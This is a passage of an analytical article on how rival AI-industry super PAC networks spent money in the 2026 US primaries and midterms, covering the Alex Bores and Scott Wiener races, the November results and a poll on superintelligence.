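The two networks disagree less than their spending suggests. Both support some safeguards, such as protections for children online, and Public First would accept a national law overriding state laws if it were comprehensive enough. Public First is also more than an arm of Anthropic. Its head, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, said it had raised $30 million before Anthropic gave $20 million (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).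 Anthropic does not allow the group to spend its gift on elections, but the gift can free up other money for them.

Both networks won more than 90% of their decided primaries, which mostly shows that they chose likely winners. Because the networks wanted different things, a high success rate can't show that voters share a network's views on AI. The technology writer Molly White (2026) documented the same practice among crypto companies in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. She found that the crypto network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Backing a favourite earns goodwill from a future member of Congress even if the money changes no votes.

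Such spending may be aimed at politicians more than at the public. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said the networks were partly sending politicians a signal. He said Leading the Future was warning them that it would target them if they pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, and Public First was promising to support them if they did.

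### Alex Bores in New York

Leading the Future gave its clearest warning in a Manhattan primary. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had led work on the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks. The law counts harm to more than 50 people as a catastrophe, so it covers disasters far smaller than extinction. Leading the Future opposed Bores's original bill and accepted a weaker version, but still spent about $8 million against him.

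Groups on the other side spent money to support him. In February, after $1.1 million had been spent on attacks against him, Public First's Democratic arm spent its first $450,000 on his behalf, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Estimates of total spending in his favour range from about $13 million to $19 million. The higher figure includes spending by other committees that support AI safety. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million.

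In public, Leading the Future called Bores's views extreme, but it kept saying that Anthropic was paying to send him to Congress. His rivals made the same claim in debates. One of them, Jack Schlossberg, said Bores was in the middle of a "civil war" between two AI companies. Bores replied that the real division was between people who wanted to regulate the powerful and people who didn't. The argument was therefore largely about corporate money, with little dispute over whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

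Bores came second on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had supported the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same rules in Congress. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. Carson had said before the vote that Public First would "win either way" because it was comfortable with Lasher too.

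Voters who wanted AI regulation could therefore choose either of the two leading candidates. The result is also not good evidence that money for AI safety is wasted. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, gave $10 million to help Lasher. Together with the money spent attacking Bores, that comes to about $18 million, close to the highest estimate of what Bores's supporters spent. The campaign did bring attention to AI. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reported.

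### Scott Wiener in California

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, won Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. He wrote a 2024 bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed, and then passed what his campaign calls the country's first AI safety law. In California, the top two primary candidates advance to the November election regardless of party. Early primary counts gave Wiener 41% and Connie Chan, a member of the city's governing board, 28%, according to 48 Hills' *Chan and Wiener will face off in November* (2026). Both were Democrats, and Pelosi supported Chan. Chan conceded the day after the November election, Torrez and Seldon (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*.

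Wiener also had far more money behind him than Chan. Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, count at least $18 million spent to support him, compared with $5 million for her. Public First gave early support worth $500,000 and reportedly added $3 million in October. That $3 million alone may have exceeded everything Chan's own campaign had raised, according to Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*. Still, Public First's two sums come to less than a fifth of the total spent to support Wiener.

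Wiener's campaign published detailed instructions about what voters should see and hear. American campaigns often do this so that outside groups, with which they may not coordinate, know which messages to pay for. Scott Wiener's campaign's *More Information* names AI safety as one of three things he would make Congress deliver, alongside affordability and standing up to Trump. In its list for television, the AI law comes last, after a $35 monthly cap on the price of insulin, insurance cover for mental health and limits on immigration agents. The messages for particular groups are about other subjects:

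- Voters over 65 should hear about insulin, mental health cover and prescription costs.
- Renters aged 25 to 45 should see his record on housing, parks and concerts.
- Latino voters should hear how he stood up to immigration agents.
- Chinese American voters should hear about policing, transport, health care costs and schools.

These instructions do not mention extinction or loss of control. They describe the AI law as putting people's safety first, which resembles the moderate wording that Rethink Priorities tested. The campaign evidently thought AI safety would help Wiener a little but did not expect it to win over any particular group.

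Chan was sceptical about AI and wanted Congress to limit job losses from it, so she did not offer voters a pro-industry alternative to Wiener. Gazetteer SF reported that her side accused him of having "cozied up to Big AI", so the money from supporters of AI safety gave her a way to present him as the industry's candidate. The best-known AI controversy of the race was about a parody chatbot of Chan that Wiener's campaign released. Axios' *Scott Wiener's AI chatbot controversy, explained* (2026) describes how the campaign lost control of what the chatbot said, leading to a row about race and gender. Valdez's *Establishment Dems Stave Off the Left in Key California Congressional Primaries* (2026) reports that Wiener's challengers on the left had attacked him over Israel in the primary.

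### The November midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from official records that, by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, where it could have affected who controlled Congress. Sledge's interviewees thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future was not short of money, since it finished with just over $20 million unspent, but it may have avoided contested races simply because it preferred safe winners.

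*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists results for each race. The table shows the main races that involved AI money. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules.

| Contest | Who spent, and on what | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1–4.8 million for the Republican | Democrat |
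| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for the Republican in his primary | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for the Republican in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Democrat |
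| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against the Republican | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for the Republican in his primary | Republican |

Democrats won six of these seven contests, and Republicans lost whether their money came from Leading the Future or from Public First. In a year when Democrats took control of Congress, a candidate's party mattered much more than which AI network supported them. Public First backed a losing Republican in Alabama and got the result it wanted in Colorado, but neither result is good evidence of how voters view AI safety.

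Data centres had a clearer effect. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and the winner in South Carolina had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats. In Kansas, an Alliance for a Better Future advertisement did address AI policy, promoting the technology and warning that Bernie Sanders and other left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican it supported lost, but the group spent only $81,000 there. Early in the year, an analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* predicted that AI would be "background music", adding to people's worries about the economy without dominating the campaign, which was a good forecast for most races.

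### A poll on superintelligence before the vote

In the last days of the campaign, Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, published its own poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted at the end of September. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the survey defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. If companies did build it, 61% expected humans to keep little or no control. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published an earlier Bryson Gillette survey of 2,000 adults, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

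These figures measure opinion about a technology, not how people meant to vote, so the article's headline greatly overstates what they show. The firm also interviewed people at the height of the September warnings, five weeks before the election, when such opposition was probably strongest.

The November results don't show whether fear of superintelligence moved votes. No ballot measure addressed it. In San Francisco, both candidates wanted limits on AI, and Wiener had a large lead before the warnings began. Bores lost in June, so his defeat doesn't show how a similar candidate would have done in October. The data centre measures show that many people will vote against the AI industry when given a direct chance, though not necessarily because they fear extinction.

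Results from more races would still be hard to interpret, because the networks chose whom to support and often avoided close contests. A campaign could learn more by sending leaflets about AI to randomly chosen households and other leaflets to the rest, then asking both groups how they voted.

None of the three candidates made global health a main theme. Wiener's health promises were about insulin and insurance for Americans. Flynn came closest. He had worked in Kenya, Liberia and Ethiopia, and his website credited him with directing a billion dollars to health programmes that save children's lives. Voters asked the local organiser how Flynn had done this. Democratic primary voters are probably the most sympathetic electorate in America for aid to poor countries, but Flynn still chose to emphasise pandemics, which threaten Oregonians too.
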